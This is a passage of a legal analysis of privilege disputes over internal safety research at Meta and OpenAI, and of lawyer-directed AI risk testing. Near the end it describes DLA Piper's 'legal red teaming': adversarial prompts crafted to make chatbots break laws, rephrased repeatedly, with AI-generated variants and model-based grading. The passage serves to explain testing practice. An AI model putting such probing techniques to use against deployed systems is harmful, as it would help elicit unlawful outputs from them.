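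- In document 3, they discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits.
- In document 4, they recounted legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which they planned to give to Meta's executives.

Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button[] up", "limit" and "update" their research. Blocking a study, which prevents anyone from learning the answer, is more serious than updating a slide, which may only correct it. The messages record only what researchers understood the lawyers to have said, though Meta did not dispute their accuracy.

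### The D.C. order

The District first complained that Meta's privilege log was insufficient. Williams agreed, and she was "perplexed" by Meta's argument that an agreement about logs in the federal litigation excused it from D.C.'s own rules. But she had read the documents herself, and both sides treated them as containing privileged communications, so she assumed, without deciding, that they were privileged.

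Her assumption left open whether a lawyer's comments on a study in progress are business advice. If they are, the privilege never covered the messages, and the District did not need an exception to obtain them.

The District also argued that Meta had waived privilege over the subject of lawyers' influence on research. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then brushes unwelcome results "under the carpet". The District also cited testimony from researchers who appear in the documents, which it said contradicted their own messages. Williams rejected both arguments. The executive was addressing the public rather than seeking an advantage in a lawsuit, and he revealed no legal advice. The researchers had answered general questions about lawyers' involvement without describing specific advice. Under this reasoning,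 a company can publicly deny suppressing research and still withhold privileged messages that cast doubt on the denial.

The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Under D.C. law, it had to show probable cause to believe that Meta consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud, and that someone misused the lawyer's advice. Williams added that, despite its name, the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", a phrase she took from a 1982 D.C. Circuit decision.

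Williams then relied on the timing and content of the advice. To limit the company's liability, Meta's lawyers told researchers to amend their work when Meta was already defending the federal litigation over teenagers' mental health. She found probable cause to believe that Meta "sought and heeded" this advice to obscure its potential liability in that litigation. Her finding of misconduct therefore concerned interference with another court's case, rather than harm to teenagers. She gave Meta seven days to produce the documents.

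Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams expressly left open whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) notes the same limit. Williams cited no evidence that a researcher had deleted anything, and only the messages to show why Meta had consulted its lawyers. The order is weakest on this second point, because the D.C. test depends on the client's purpose.

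Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and said that no research findings had been deleted or destroyed, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Much of the disputed advice concerned a study's design or how researchers presented its results, and Meta's denial does not rule out changes to either.

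### The second rationale and the appeal

Meta asked Williams to reconsider, and she refused on 5 January 2026. She wrote that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also declined to consider sworn statements Meta submitted about what the lawyers meant.

Her reasoning had changed too. Williams now held that the messages, if true, were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud", according to the new order as quoted in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, filed in support of Meta. The misconduct was now the deception of the public that the District alleged in its own suit, rather than interference with the federal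 litigation.

This second rationale is harder to support than the first. The exception applies only to communications that furthered the fraud, and a communication can be evidence of fraud without having furthered it. An ordinary confession to a defence lawyer, for example, is direct evidence of a crime but remains privileged. The District alleged that the violations were continuing, so it could have argued that trimming the research helped Meta keep misleading users. But the executive's interview took place more than a year before the earliest of the four documents, so the advice cannot have contributed to that denial.

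Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for mandamus, the same unusual remedy that FirstEnergy obtained from the Sixth Circuit. The court refused on 16 July 2026, saying it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used lawyers' advice to further a fraud (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). Meta therefore had to hand over the four documents (Hughes's *Meta must give DC docs on instructions to researchers about reporting findings* (2026)).

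That standard is very favourable to the trial judge, because the appeals judges did not have to agree with Williams, only to find that her conclusion was not indisputably wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) accurately summarizes the result as a holding that she had committed no "clear and indisputable error". Her order remains a trial judge's ruling, and a plaintiff in another case cannot cite the refusal as the appeals court's endorsement of her broad definition of misconduct.

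### The federal rulings in California

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who oversaw discovery in the federal litigation, considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. He agreed with the plaintiffs on the principle. Berman's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* quotes his explanation that a California lawyer may not advise a client to destroy or alter evidence unlawfully, and that protecting such advice would defeat the reasons for the privilege. The misconduct at issue was spoliation, so Kang asked whether anyone had destroyed evidence or changed it irreversibly.

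After reading the documents privately, he questioned both sides about the advice and reviewed sworn statements from the employees involved, who denied that the lawyers had told them to "delete, conceal, alter, or amend research data, results, or conclusions". Most of the dispute concerned one project, the MYST study.

The language at issue in documents 1 and 2 came from the proposal for the study. One researcher had written that "ultimately" the language was not modified, which Kang took to mean that the staff had discussed a change and then dropped it. Meta had already given the plaintiffs seven versions of the study. It confirmed that it had also kept versions of the proposal from before the lawyers' advice, but it had not given those to the plaintiffs.

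Kang found no mention of changing evidence in the redacted messages in document 3. At most, they showed that researchers had talked with lawyers about redesigning the study. But the lawyers had suggested several edits to the slides in document 4, and the slides did change. In both cases Meta still had the earlier versions and had not produced them.

Kang denied the plaintiffs' motion and left the messages themselves privileged, but he ordered Meta to hand over the earlier drafts, which it had withheld until then. The plaintiffs could then compare the texts and use any changes as evidence. If Meta failed to produce the drafts, or they did not exist, "a fundamental premise" of the decision would be missing, and the plaintiffs could renew their request.

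Kang decided the dispute over the four documents on 12 January 2026, and *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the decision two days later. Berman quotes an opinion dated 5 June, but this is probably the public version of the January order rather than a new decision. It contains wording that the Chamber and NetChoice had already quoted from the January order. In it Kang also expected the D.C. documents to emerge "imminently", which fits January better than June, when Meta's petition had been pending for months.

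State attorneys general tried again to apply the exception to messages in which in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck. In a separate order on 18 May, Kang required Meta to produce the original deck but again protected the messages, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The court unsealed that order in early June, a few days before the date on the opinion that Berman discusses.

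### The Los Angeles ruling

Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversaw a third set of similar suits, in California's state courts. On 15 January 2026 she reached the same result as Kang and stated a more general rule, which the Chamber and NetChoice quote. Under that rule, lawyers' advice about the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it is privileged, provided that evidence about the research "is not destroyed and is not concealed in litigation". She saw no evidence of destruction or concealment.

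Under Kuhl's rule, plaintiffs may tell a jury what the research found, how the company described it, which direction it took and that the company never published it. They may not reveal the legal advice that led to those choices, but they could still prove that researchers had planned to study a particular harm and then stopped.

### Why the same documents produced opposite results

The judges applied different definitions of misconduct. Williams thought it was enough that the lawyers' advice might obscure Meta's liability, whereas both California judges required the destruction or concealment of evidence. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to soften a sentence, liability becomes harder to prove but the original sentence survives in the file, so the advice can easily meet Williams's definition without meeting the California judges' definition.

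Williams and Kang also relied on different evidence. Williams relied on what the messages said and did not accept Meta's later explanations. She described the lawyers in documents 1 and 2 as telling researchers to remove portions of "research". Kang, who had more information, identified the text as part of a study proposal and concluded that nobody had changed it. If he was right, the most alarming messages record advice that the researchers did not follow. D.C.'s exception may still apply, since it can cover a plan that fails, but it is much harder to argue that Meta "heeded" the lawyers.

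Williams and Kang may also have had to apply different standards of proof. Williams needed only probable cause. The Chamber and NetChoice cite a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision, *In re Napster*, as an example of the stricter more-likely-than-not standard. Kang wrote that the D.C. formulation was not identical to the one he had to apply, and that different conclusions should not be surprising.

His approach is more convincing as a reading of the exception. It is also more useful to opponents, because an original draft is better evidence of what researchers knew than a chat message about a lawyer's objection to it. Under his ruling, an AI company that let lawyers edit a report on a dangerous capability would have to produce the engineers' first version.

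Preserving drafts is a limited remedy. Comparing two versions shows what changed but not why, and the reason can matter to a jury deciding whether a company meant to deceive anyone. If lawyers persuade a team to drop a question before anyone writes it down, no earlier draft will contain it. If they persuade the team not to run a study, there are no data to recover, and the same would be true of an AI safety test.

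### The Chamber and NetChoice brief

The business groups asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse Williams because her reasoning could apply to almost any advice about legal risk. Companies consult lawyers partly to avoid losing lawsuits, and useful advice often makes an opponent's case harder to prove. If that counts as obfuscation, the exception applies to the ordinary work of a corporate lawyer, especially when a company is already being sued and most needs advice.

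The groups gave examples of legitimate editing. A lawyer may point out that a draft presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, or warn staff against writing "this is negligence" when they don't know the word's legal meaning. Such advice can make a document more accurate. The groups accepted that the privilege should not protect advice to destroy evidence or unlawfully conceal it, but said that Williams had found no probable cause for either.

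They considered the second rationale even more dangerous. Companies that sell to consumers often face accusations of fraud. If a court can remove privilege because a message is relevant to the accusation, the plaintiff can determine, by choosing which claim to bring, whether the defendant may speak to its lawyers in confidence. Williams had identified no connection between the researchers' internal messages and any statement Meta made to users.

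The brief also criticized her procedure, saying that a judge who privately reads disputed messages and suspects misconduct should give the company a chance to explain them. Otherwise, companies would have to explain the messages beforehand, which means describing the confidential advice to defend its confidentiality. The groups argued that a company unsure what a court will do may stop asking lawyers to review sensitive work, or tell staff to write less. They quoted the warning in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is little better than none.

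The procedural objection is the strongest, because the evidence Williams declined to consider affected the result in California. The groups are less persuasive when they treat the disputed advice as routine "document hygiene". According to Williams, the advice in documents 1 and 2 was to remove signs of what Meta knew because investigators might use them, which is different from correcting an exaggeration. NHTSA made GM disavow its list of words to avoid, even though the list also contained sensible drafting advice. Advice can be lawful and privileged and still make it harder for a company's managers to recognize a danger.

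The prediction about self-censorship is plausible but untested. If lawyers had already told researchers to leave sensitive findings out of their reports, that advice could have made the reports less candid, and protecting it would do little to encourage candour in the research.

### The virtual-reality researchers

Former employees have made similar allegations about Meta's virtual-reality products. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, and said lawyers had helped limit what researchers could study and record. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division that makes these products. The approvals show that research continued,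 but not whether lawyers changed particular studies.

State attorneys general later planned to call Sattizahn to testify in their trial against Meta in Oakland that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that these conversations were legal advice. On 21 August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of his testimony on that ground, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said she would examine the conversations one by one and would not protect an instruction from "a lawyer with a business hat on" to change research. But she ruled that one exhibit was protected because it consisted entirely of a Meta lawyer's legal opinion.

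Gonzalez Rogers went further than Kang and considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which is not privileged. She applied the Ninth Circuit's primary-purpose test and thought the main purpose of discussing a live study was to conduct it. If she had applied this view to the four documents, the plaintiffs might have obtained many of the messages without proving any misconduct.

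She also explained what plaintiffs could do if a conversation was privileged. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change report "A" and the company then issues it as "A1", the instruction stays confidential, but the researcher can testify about what report A contained, as long as that content is not legal in nature. Kang's order to produce earlier versions has the same result, except that plaintiffs get the document itself instead of a witness's memory of it.

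Her remarks have limited authority. She made them at a hearing five days before the states settled, so no appeals court reviewed them. She also doubted that Sattizahn's testimony was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case concerned Instagram and Facebook. Kuhl had already restricted his testimony in a Los Angeles trial, and Gonzalez Rogers attributed the difference to California's separate standard for privilege. State and federal courts in California could therefore treat the same lawyer's comment on a safety study differently. An AI company in California would face the same uncertainty if its lawyers commented on tests in progress.

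### The trials and the settlement

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. Campaigners welcomed the verdict, as they had one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams' *Earthquake for Big Tech* (2026)). Kuhl had upheld Meta's privilege claim in the Los Angeles cases two months earlier, so the jury there presumably never read the lawyers' advice, which suggests that plaintiffs can win such a case without it.

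The Breathitt County school district in Kentucky brought the first federal test case, which the parties had chosen from about 1,200 similar ones. The district wanted more than $60 million for a programme to counteract the effects of social media on its students. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta settled with the district in May 2026, before the case reached a jury, on undisclosed terms.

The states' trial began in Oakland in August. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just started to testify when Meta and the attorneys general announced a settlement on 26 August. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not yet testified. Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt the same safety features. The features include a combined two-hour daily limit for children on Instagram and Facebook. *In Largest Big Tech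 Settlement Ever* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reproduces the statement by D.C.'s attorney general that set out these terms.

The agreement also resolved the D.C. suit, for between $90.4 million and $129.4 million, six weeks after the D.C. Court of Appeals had refused to help Meta. The District therefore never got to use the four documents at trial. Kang had told the federal plaintiffs that they could return to him if the documents became public elsewhere, but the states settled soon after D.C. won access. There is no public sign that any jury read the disputed messages. The messages may have added to the pressure on Meta to settle, but the company also faced testimony from its own executives and claims from dozens of other states, so the effect of the messages can't be isolated.

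### Late releases from Meta's privilege logs

The largest privilege dispute in the federal litigation involved 73,841 documents. Meta took them off its privilege logs and released them months after the parties had finished gathering evidence, according to *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026). In March 2026 the school districts and attorneys general told the judge that they would seek sanctions for this "extremely belated production".

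Each of the 73,841 claims that Meta eventually withdrew had kept a document from the plaintiffs while they were questioning witnesses. The tobacco companies also withdrew many of their claims in Minnesota. The number alone does not prove that Meta acted in bad faith, because companies reviewing millions of pages make mistakes and sometimes withdraw defensible claims to avoid a dispute. Without the total number of documents Meta had listed, it is also unclear whether 73,841 is a small fraction or most of them.

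Plaintiffs made a similar complaint in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a case about AI training. They objected that Meta had served a log with 1,919 new entries less than two hours before the deadline for gathering evidence.

No ruling on sanctions over the 73,841 documents appears to have become public before the states settled. Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The states no longer needed the documents after settling, but the many school districts and families whose cases remained still did.

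Judges can respond to excessive privilege claims by reading the documents and ordering their release, and they can also treat a bad privilege log as a loss of the privilege. Williams declined to do this, partly because she had been able to read all four documents. In a case described by the Delaware Courts, a plaintiff sorted thousands of withheld documents into eleven broad categories and served the log months late. The defendants asked the court to order the plaintiff to produce everything on its logs, including any documents that were privileged. The risk of such an order would give companies a strong reason to log carefully, but the order can also punish a client for its lawyers' carelessness.

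Courts can fine the lawyers as well. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) describes a federal case in California in which the judge sanctioned both the defendant and its outside law firm for repeated bad faith, including making frivolous arguments and withholding required documents. Plaintiffs would have to prove comparable conduct to obtain such a penalty against Meta, and a high rate of withdrawn privilege claims would be only part of that proof.

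Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, would probably not help the plaintiffs. Berman explains that it allows sanctions only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the material and it cannot be restored or replaced. The documents Meta produced late still exist, as do the earlier versions that Kang ordered it to produce. The harm is the delay, which a fine would not undo. Letting the plaintiffs question witnesses again at Meta's expense would address it more directly, because they could ask Meta's researchers about documents they had not seen the first time.

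## OpenAI's privilege claims in the copyright litigation

Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how courts treat an AI company's internal messages. Authors and news publishers accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models, and a federal court in New York is handling their cases together. The cases are relevant to risk assessments even though they concern copyright, because OpenAI also tried to withhold messages about the safety and technical risks of its models, and the test for privilege is the same for any subject.

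In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery, rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over messages between its staff. In November she ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' messages about deleting two collections of pirated books. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the cases, set aside the November order in *Opinion & Order* (2026).

### The order of 1 October 2025

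Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's privilege claims for most of the requested documents because they did not qualify as legal advice. One was a spreadsheet of prompts and their outputs. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* reports that OpenAI argued its staff and lawyers had generated the prompts after in-house counsel told them to "collaborate and communicate regarding copyright compliance measures for product outputs". OpenAI also said the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice.

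Wang held that the spreadsheet was a business document and ordered OpenAI to produce it. In-house lawyers had written no comments or entries in it, and nobody had marked it as privileged or confidential. Two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but she did not think that made it privileged.

This ruling is the most relevant to red-teaming because a red-teaming log, in which testers enter prompts and record what the model does, has much the same form as the spreadsheet. To withhold such a log, a company will need more than evidence that a lawyer asked for the work. If lawyers had added their analysis to the spreadsheet, OpenAI could probably have redacted their comments, but it would still have had to produce the prompts and outputs.

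OpenAI also claimed privilege over several conversations among its staff, some of them on the workplace messaging service Slack:

- **Model safety and training.** In some messages, employees were "contemplating not listening to legal advice" but did not state the advice. They also asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without revealing the question. Wang ordered disclosure.
- **Technical issues and risks.** Wang ordered disclosure of messages between employees that neither contained earlier legal advice nor applied legal principles to the company's conduct. Across these two sets of Slack messages, she let two redactions stand because they recorded advice from OpenAI's lawyers.
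- **Training ChatGPT models.** In one email thread, Wang ordered disclosure of a general question between employees who were not lawyers, but protected a passage that repeated legal advice.

The messages on model safety could be awkward for OpenAI at trial. The plaintiffs may be able to show that employees considered ignoring their lawyers, but cannot find out what the lawyers recommended. An AI company would be in a similar position if its staff discussed whether to release a model despite a legal warning.

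OpenAI had set up another Slack channel on its general counsel's instructions, for legal advice on copyright, strategy and products. It tried to withhold every message in the channel. Wang considered each message separately, as she would with emails, and protected only those that asked for or gave legal advice. Favro notes that other courts may do the same. A company would therefore gain little protection by moving all its safety discussions into a "legal" channel.

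Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce a conversation about deleting material from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that hosts pirated books. According to *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, she found most of the messages "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". The only contribution from a lawyer was Jason Kwon's renaming of the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang held that a document's title, or a change to it, is privileged only if the title itself reveals privileged information.

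Favro advises companies, when they create privileged documents, to label them and add a sentence explaining their purpose. The lack of a label counted against the privilege claim over the spreadsheet, but a label probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since the spreadsheet contained no legal advice. He also points out that Wang protected lawyers' advice on model safety and technical risks.

### The deletion of Books1 and Books2

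In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train its earlier models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had already stopped using them and that nobody sued over its training on books until a year after the deletion.

The authors suing OpenAI say that these are the only training datasets the company has ever deleted, and that staff knew them as "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" (Class Plaintiffs, 2025). They also say the data was still in use when OpenAI deleted it, but the supporting evidence is redacted in the public version of their brief. OpenAI later recovered copies and gave them to the authors, who consider them incomplete.

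The authors wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted the datasets, because the reasons might show that it knew it was breaking the law. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Over sixteen months, OpenAI gave several different answers:

- In March and April 2024, its lawyers wrote to the authors and then to the court that OpenAI had deleted the datasets "due to" their non-use.
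- In January 2025, Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer testifying on the company's behalf, said that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer further questions about the deletion.
- In May 2025, OpenAI told Wang that it was not preventing the authors from asking whether non-use had caused the deletion. She ordered a second deposition on that basis.
- In June 2025, three days after the authors announced the topics for that deposition, OpenAI withdrew the 2024 letters and substituted versions that did not mention non-use.
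- In July 2025, Trinh refused, on counsel's instructions, to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe it had any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

On 24 November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege. She ordered it to produce its 2022 written communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, along with internal references to LibGen that it had withheld as privileged. She also ordered the in-house lawyers involved to testify for two hours each. She wrote that the messages were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). In December she suspended the production of documents while Stein considered OpenAI's objection.

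### Why Stein rejected the findings of waiver

Wang gave three grounds for waiver. One was that OpenAI had revealed one privileged reason for the deletion, non-use, and could not then hide the others. OpenAI replied that non-use was only the "occasion" for its discussions with lawyers, not a reason for the deletion. Wang cited a dictionary definition of "due to" as "because of".

Stein did not need to decide what the phrase meant, because the letters had not revealed any advice from a lawyer and so disclosed nothing privileged. He quoted the Sixth Circuit's statement in *FirstEnergy* that disclosing non-privileged material "never waives" the privilege.

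He was right on this point, because the privilege protects communications with lawyers, not a company's motives as such. But the same reasoning weakens OpenAI's claim that all its reasons for deleting the datasets were privileged, a statement Stein called "inartful". If engineers wanted to delete the datasets because nobody used them, that reason did not become privileged when a lawyer joined the discussion.

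Wang's second ground was that OpenAI had made its privilege claims "a moving target". At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said that the changes of position were "not a good look" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). But he found in his opinion that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over requests for legal advice and the lawyers' answers. He contrasted this with cases where a party had added new privilege claims to its log or rewritten the log to suit its arguments.

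This is the least convincing part of his opinion. A district judge is supposed to defer to a magistrate judge on discovery disputes, and Wang had ordered the second deposition because OpenAI said it would allow questions about non-use. Stein himself called the instruction to Trinh "improper", but his opinion did not order Trinh to answer. Such an order would have addressed the misconduct without exposing the lawyers' advice. In March 2026 Wang found that OpenAI had not properly prepared another witness and that objections had obstructed his questioning, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She also ordered the production of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

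Wang's third ground was that OpenAI had put its state of mind at issue. OpenAI had removed a good-faith defence from its formal answer to the authors' complaint, but it still denied wilful infringement. Wang reasoned that denying wilfulness amounts to claiming good faith, and that a company cannot do so while hiding what its lawyers told it. She said OpenAI could keep its privilege if it gave up both its good-faith defence and "any factual arguments" against wilfulness, according to the order as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again* (2025).

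Stein held that this was legally wrong. The authors have to prove wilfulness, and a defendant who denies it is only requiring them to do so. A defendant who claims good faith has to prove that it honestly believed its actions were lawful, and a court can then limit damages to $200 per infringement. In some cases the plaintiff cannot prove wilfulness and the defendant cannot prove good faith either. Under the law of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, a party waives privilege in this way only if it relies on its lawyers' advice to make its case, for example by asserting that it believed its conduct was legal.

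OpenAI had warned that Wang's approach would let any plaintiff defeat privilege by alleging that the defendant acted knowingly. The defendant would then have to leave the allegation unanswered or disclose its lawyers' files. The objection is persuasive, and it applies equally to a claim that an AI company knowingly released a dangerous model.

### The defence that OpenAI gave up

To keep its privilege, OpenAI promised through its lawyers at the January hearing not to argue that it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal. It can still argue that its copying was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, and present facts to rebut the claim of wilfulness. But if its witnesses testify that employees thought their work was lawful, it risks having to disclose the legal advice. It has also given up the chance to reduce damages to $200 per infringement. OpenAI separately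 promised not to rely on any non-privileged reason for deleting the datasets, so it cannot give the jury the innocent explanation that they were not in use.

An AI company would face a similar trade-off if hospitals accused it of knowingly releasing a model that could break into their systems. It could deny the allegation and present evidence of the safeguards it had installed without exposing its lawyers' advice. But it could not have an executive testify that the release seemed to comply with a safety law and then withhold what lawyers had told that executive about the law.

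Giving up testimony about its legal beliefs might hurt this company less than it hurt OpenAI, because a negligence claim depends mainly on whether the company took reasonable care, and its beliefs about the law may matter little. An engineer could still testify that the safeguards seemed adequate, which is a belief about safety. Stein's opinion, which concerns beliefs about legality, does not address such testimony.

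The company would lose much more if it had put its safety testing under lawyers' direction and claimed privilege over the results, because its best evidence of care would be among the documents it had withheld. If the engineer thought the safeguards adequate because of a privileged test report, the hospitals could argue that the company was relying on the report and had to produce it. The company might have to choose between using a favourable assessment and keeping an unfavourable one secret. A court hearing the case under state law could apply a different waiver rule.

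### The crime-fraud argument and Kadrey v. Meta

The authors also argued that the crime-fraud exception applied because OpenAI had deleted the datasets to hide its piracy and destroy evidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* quotes a lawyer who had never seen anyone assert the exception in a copyright case.

Wang privately read a sample of the messages and rejected the argument. OpenAI discussed the deletion after the alleged crime, which was downloading pirated books, so the discussions could not have furthered it. She also refused to treat the deletion as spoliation merely because OpenAI had faced "substantial legal uncertainty" at the time. Stein upheld both conclusions and noted that OpenAI had given the authors the copies it recovered. The authors might have had a stronger case if the data had been permanently lost, as could happen with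 the records of a safety test.

A similar argument failed in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors sued Meta over its use of pirated books to train AI. The plaintiffs said that Meta had distributed more than 40 terabytes of pirated material to other people while downloading from Anna's Archive, another pirate library. But they also said that the disputed document dated from 27 June 2024, after the downloading had ended. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson read the document privately, then rejected the argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025), issued on 24 September. He held that the timing defeated the argument, since the plaintiffs had cited no authority for applying the exception to a document created after the crime was complete.

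This timing rule would also protect most legal advice that an AI company seeks after an accident. It would be less useful to a company that was still deceiving customers about a known hazard when it consulted its lawyers, because the wrongdoing would be ongoing. The District of Columbia alleged this kind of continuing deception in its case over Meta's research on teenagers.

Hixson's ruling on ordinary privilege resembles Wang's October order. He found that the document had no single primary purpose, so he examined its entries separately. Meta could redact the advice its lawyers had written, but not entries by an employee who was not a lawyer, even though that employee had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". The employee was carrying out a business compliance policy and had neither asked for legal advice nor repeated any. Many AI companies could face the same problem if their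 release procedures include a step called "legal review".

### Lawsuits over harm to people

Plaintiffs who sue over deaths or injuries linked to chatbots have a stronger reason than copyright owners to ask for safety records, because negligence can depend on what a company knew about a danger and how it responded. OpenAI faces such claims from survivors, victims' families and the provincial government over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologized for the company's failure to alert the police about the banned account.

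On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman had tried to keep them sealed. Corley found that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in seeing court records. She considered a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

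OpenAI cited an ongoing police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. OpenAI also failed to show that a US law restricting disclosure of electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. Corley set the release for 8 December but withheld conversations about making weapons and explosives. The parties must propose a narrow sealing arrangement for those conversations.

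The Tumbler Ridge order is about sealing, not privilege, because OpenAI was trying to keep the conversations from the public rather than from the plaintiffs. The conversations can show how ChatGPT responded to Van Rootselaar, but not why OpenAI banned the account without calling the police.

The answer could be in staff messages about that decision. If OpenAI claimed privilege over them, a judge who followed Wang's October order would examine each message separately. The plaintiffs would probably receive safety staff's assessments of the threat, while a lawyer's advice on whether the company had a legal duty to warn the police would stay protected.

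## AI risk testing directed by lawyers

OpenAI's lawyers had written nothing in the spreadsheet of prompts and outputs that Wang ordered the company to disclose. Some law firms and software vendors now recommend that lawyers commission AI risk tests from the start, to strengthen the company's claim to privilege over the results. Before Wang's order, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that no court had directly ruled on such a claim. They thought privilege would probably apply if lawyers directed the tests in order to advise on legal compliance, but warned that "there are no guarantees".

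### The recommended arrangement

The three authors wrote for privacy and AI governance professionals, and at least two of them worked at a law firm called Luminos.Law. They recommend an arrangement modelled on Target's two separate investigations of its data breach:

- An outside law firm runs the tests itself or hires the testers. The engagement letter states that the work will help the firm give legal advice about the model.
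- A different team, and a different vendor if the company uses one, tests the model for business purposes.
- The lawyers' report connects each finding to a legal risk, and the lawyers record how they relied on the testers' work.
- Only employees who deal with those legal risks see the results. The company tracks who has copies and tells recipients not to pass them on.
- The company tells regulators and the public nothing about the lawyers' tests, or as little as possible, because even a summary could waive privilege over the findings behind it.

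These steps respond closely to the factors that judges considered in the data-breach cases. They suit some tests better than others. Eichen and colleagues give the examples of lawyers checking whether a model's output is too similar to a copyrighted text, or whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. In both examples, the lawyers need the test to answer a legal question.

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon mainly measures how dangerous the model is. Eichen and colleagues expect privilege to be harder to claim for general performance tests with no defined regulatory context. They add that routinely involving lawyers in tests without a concrete legal question may weaken the claim. The findings that matter most to public safety may therefore be among the hardest to keep privileged, unless a statute creates a specific duty that the lawyers can advise on.

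### DLA Piper's "legal red teaming"

DLA Piper, a global law firm, sells a service it calls legal red teaming. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Lawyers list the laws that could apply to a client's chatbot and write prompts meant to make the chatbot break those laws. They ask the same question in several ways, as they would with an evasive witness, and score each answer from 1 for minimal risk to 5 for critical risk. An AI tool then generates many variations of the prompts that succeeded. Another model, trained on the lawyers' scores, grades the answers, and the lawyers check a sample of its grades. The firm reports the riskiest answers to the developers so they can add safeguards.

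DLA Piper's follow-up paper, *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), lists a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and physicians among the systems the firm had tested. The firm also formed an alliance with Scale AI, which does technical red-teaming.

DLA Piper's sales material gives more attention to secrecy. In an October 2025 sheet, *Legal red teaming for retail companies*, the firm offers to test and repair chatbots "without creating a potentially problematic regulatory or litigation record". After the repairs, it can run a final test for a public or regulatory report. A regulator who received only that report would learn how the repaired chatbot performed, but not which dangers the company had found earlier or how hard they were to fix.

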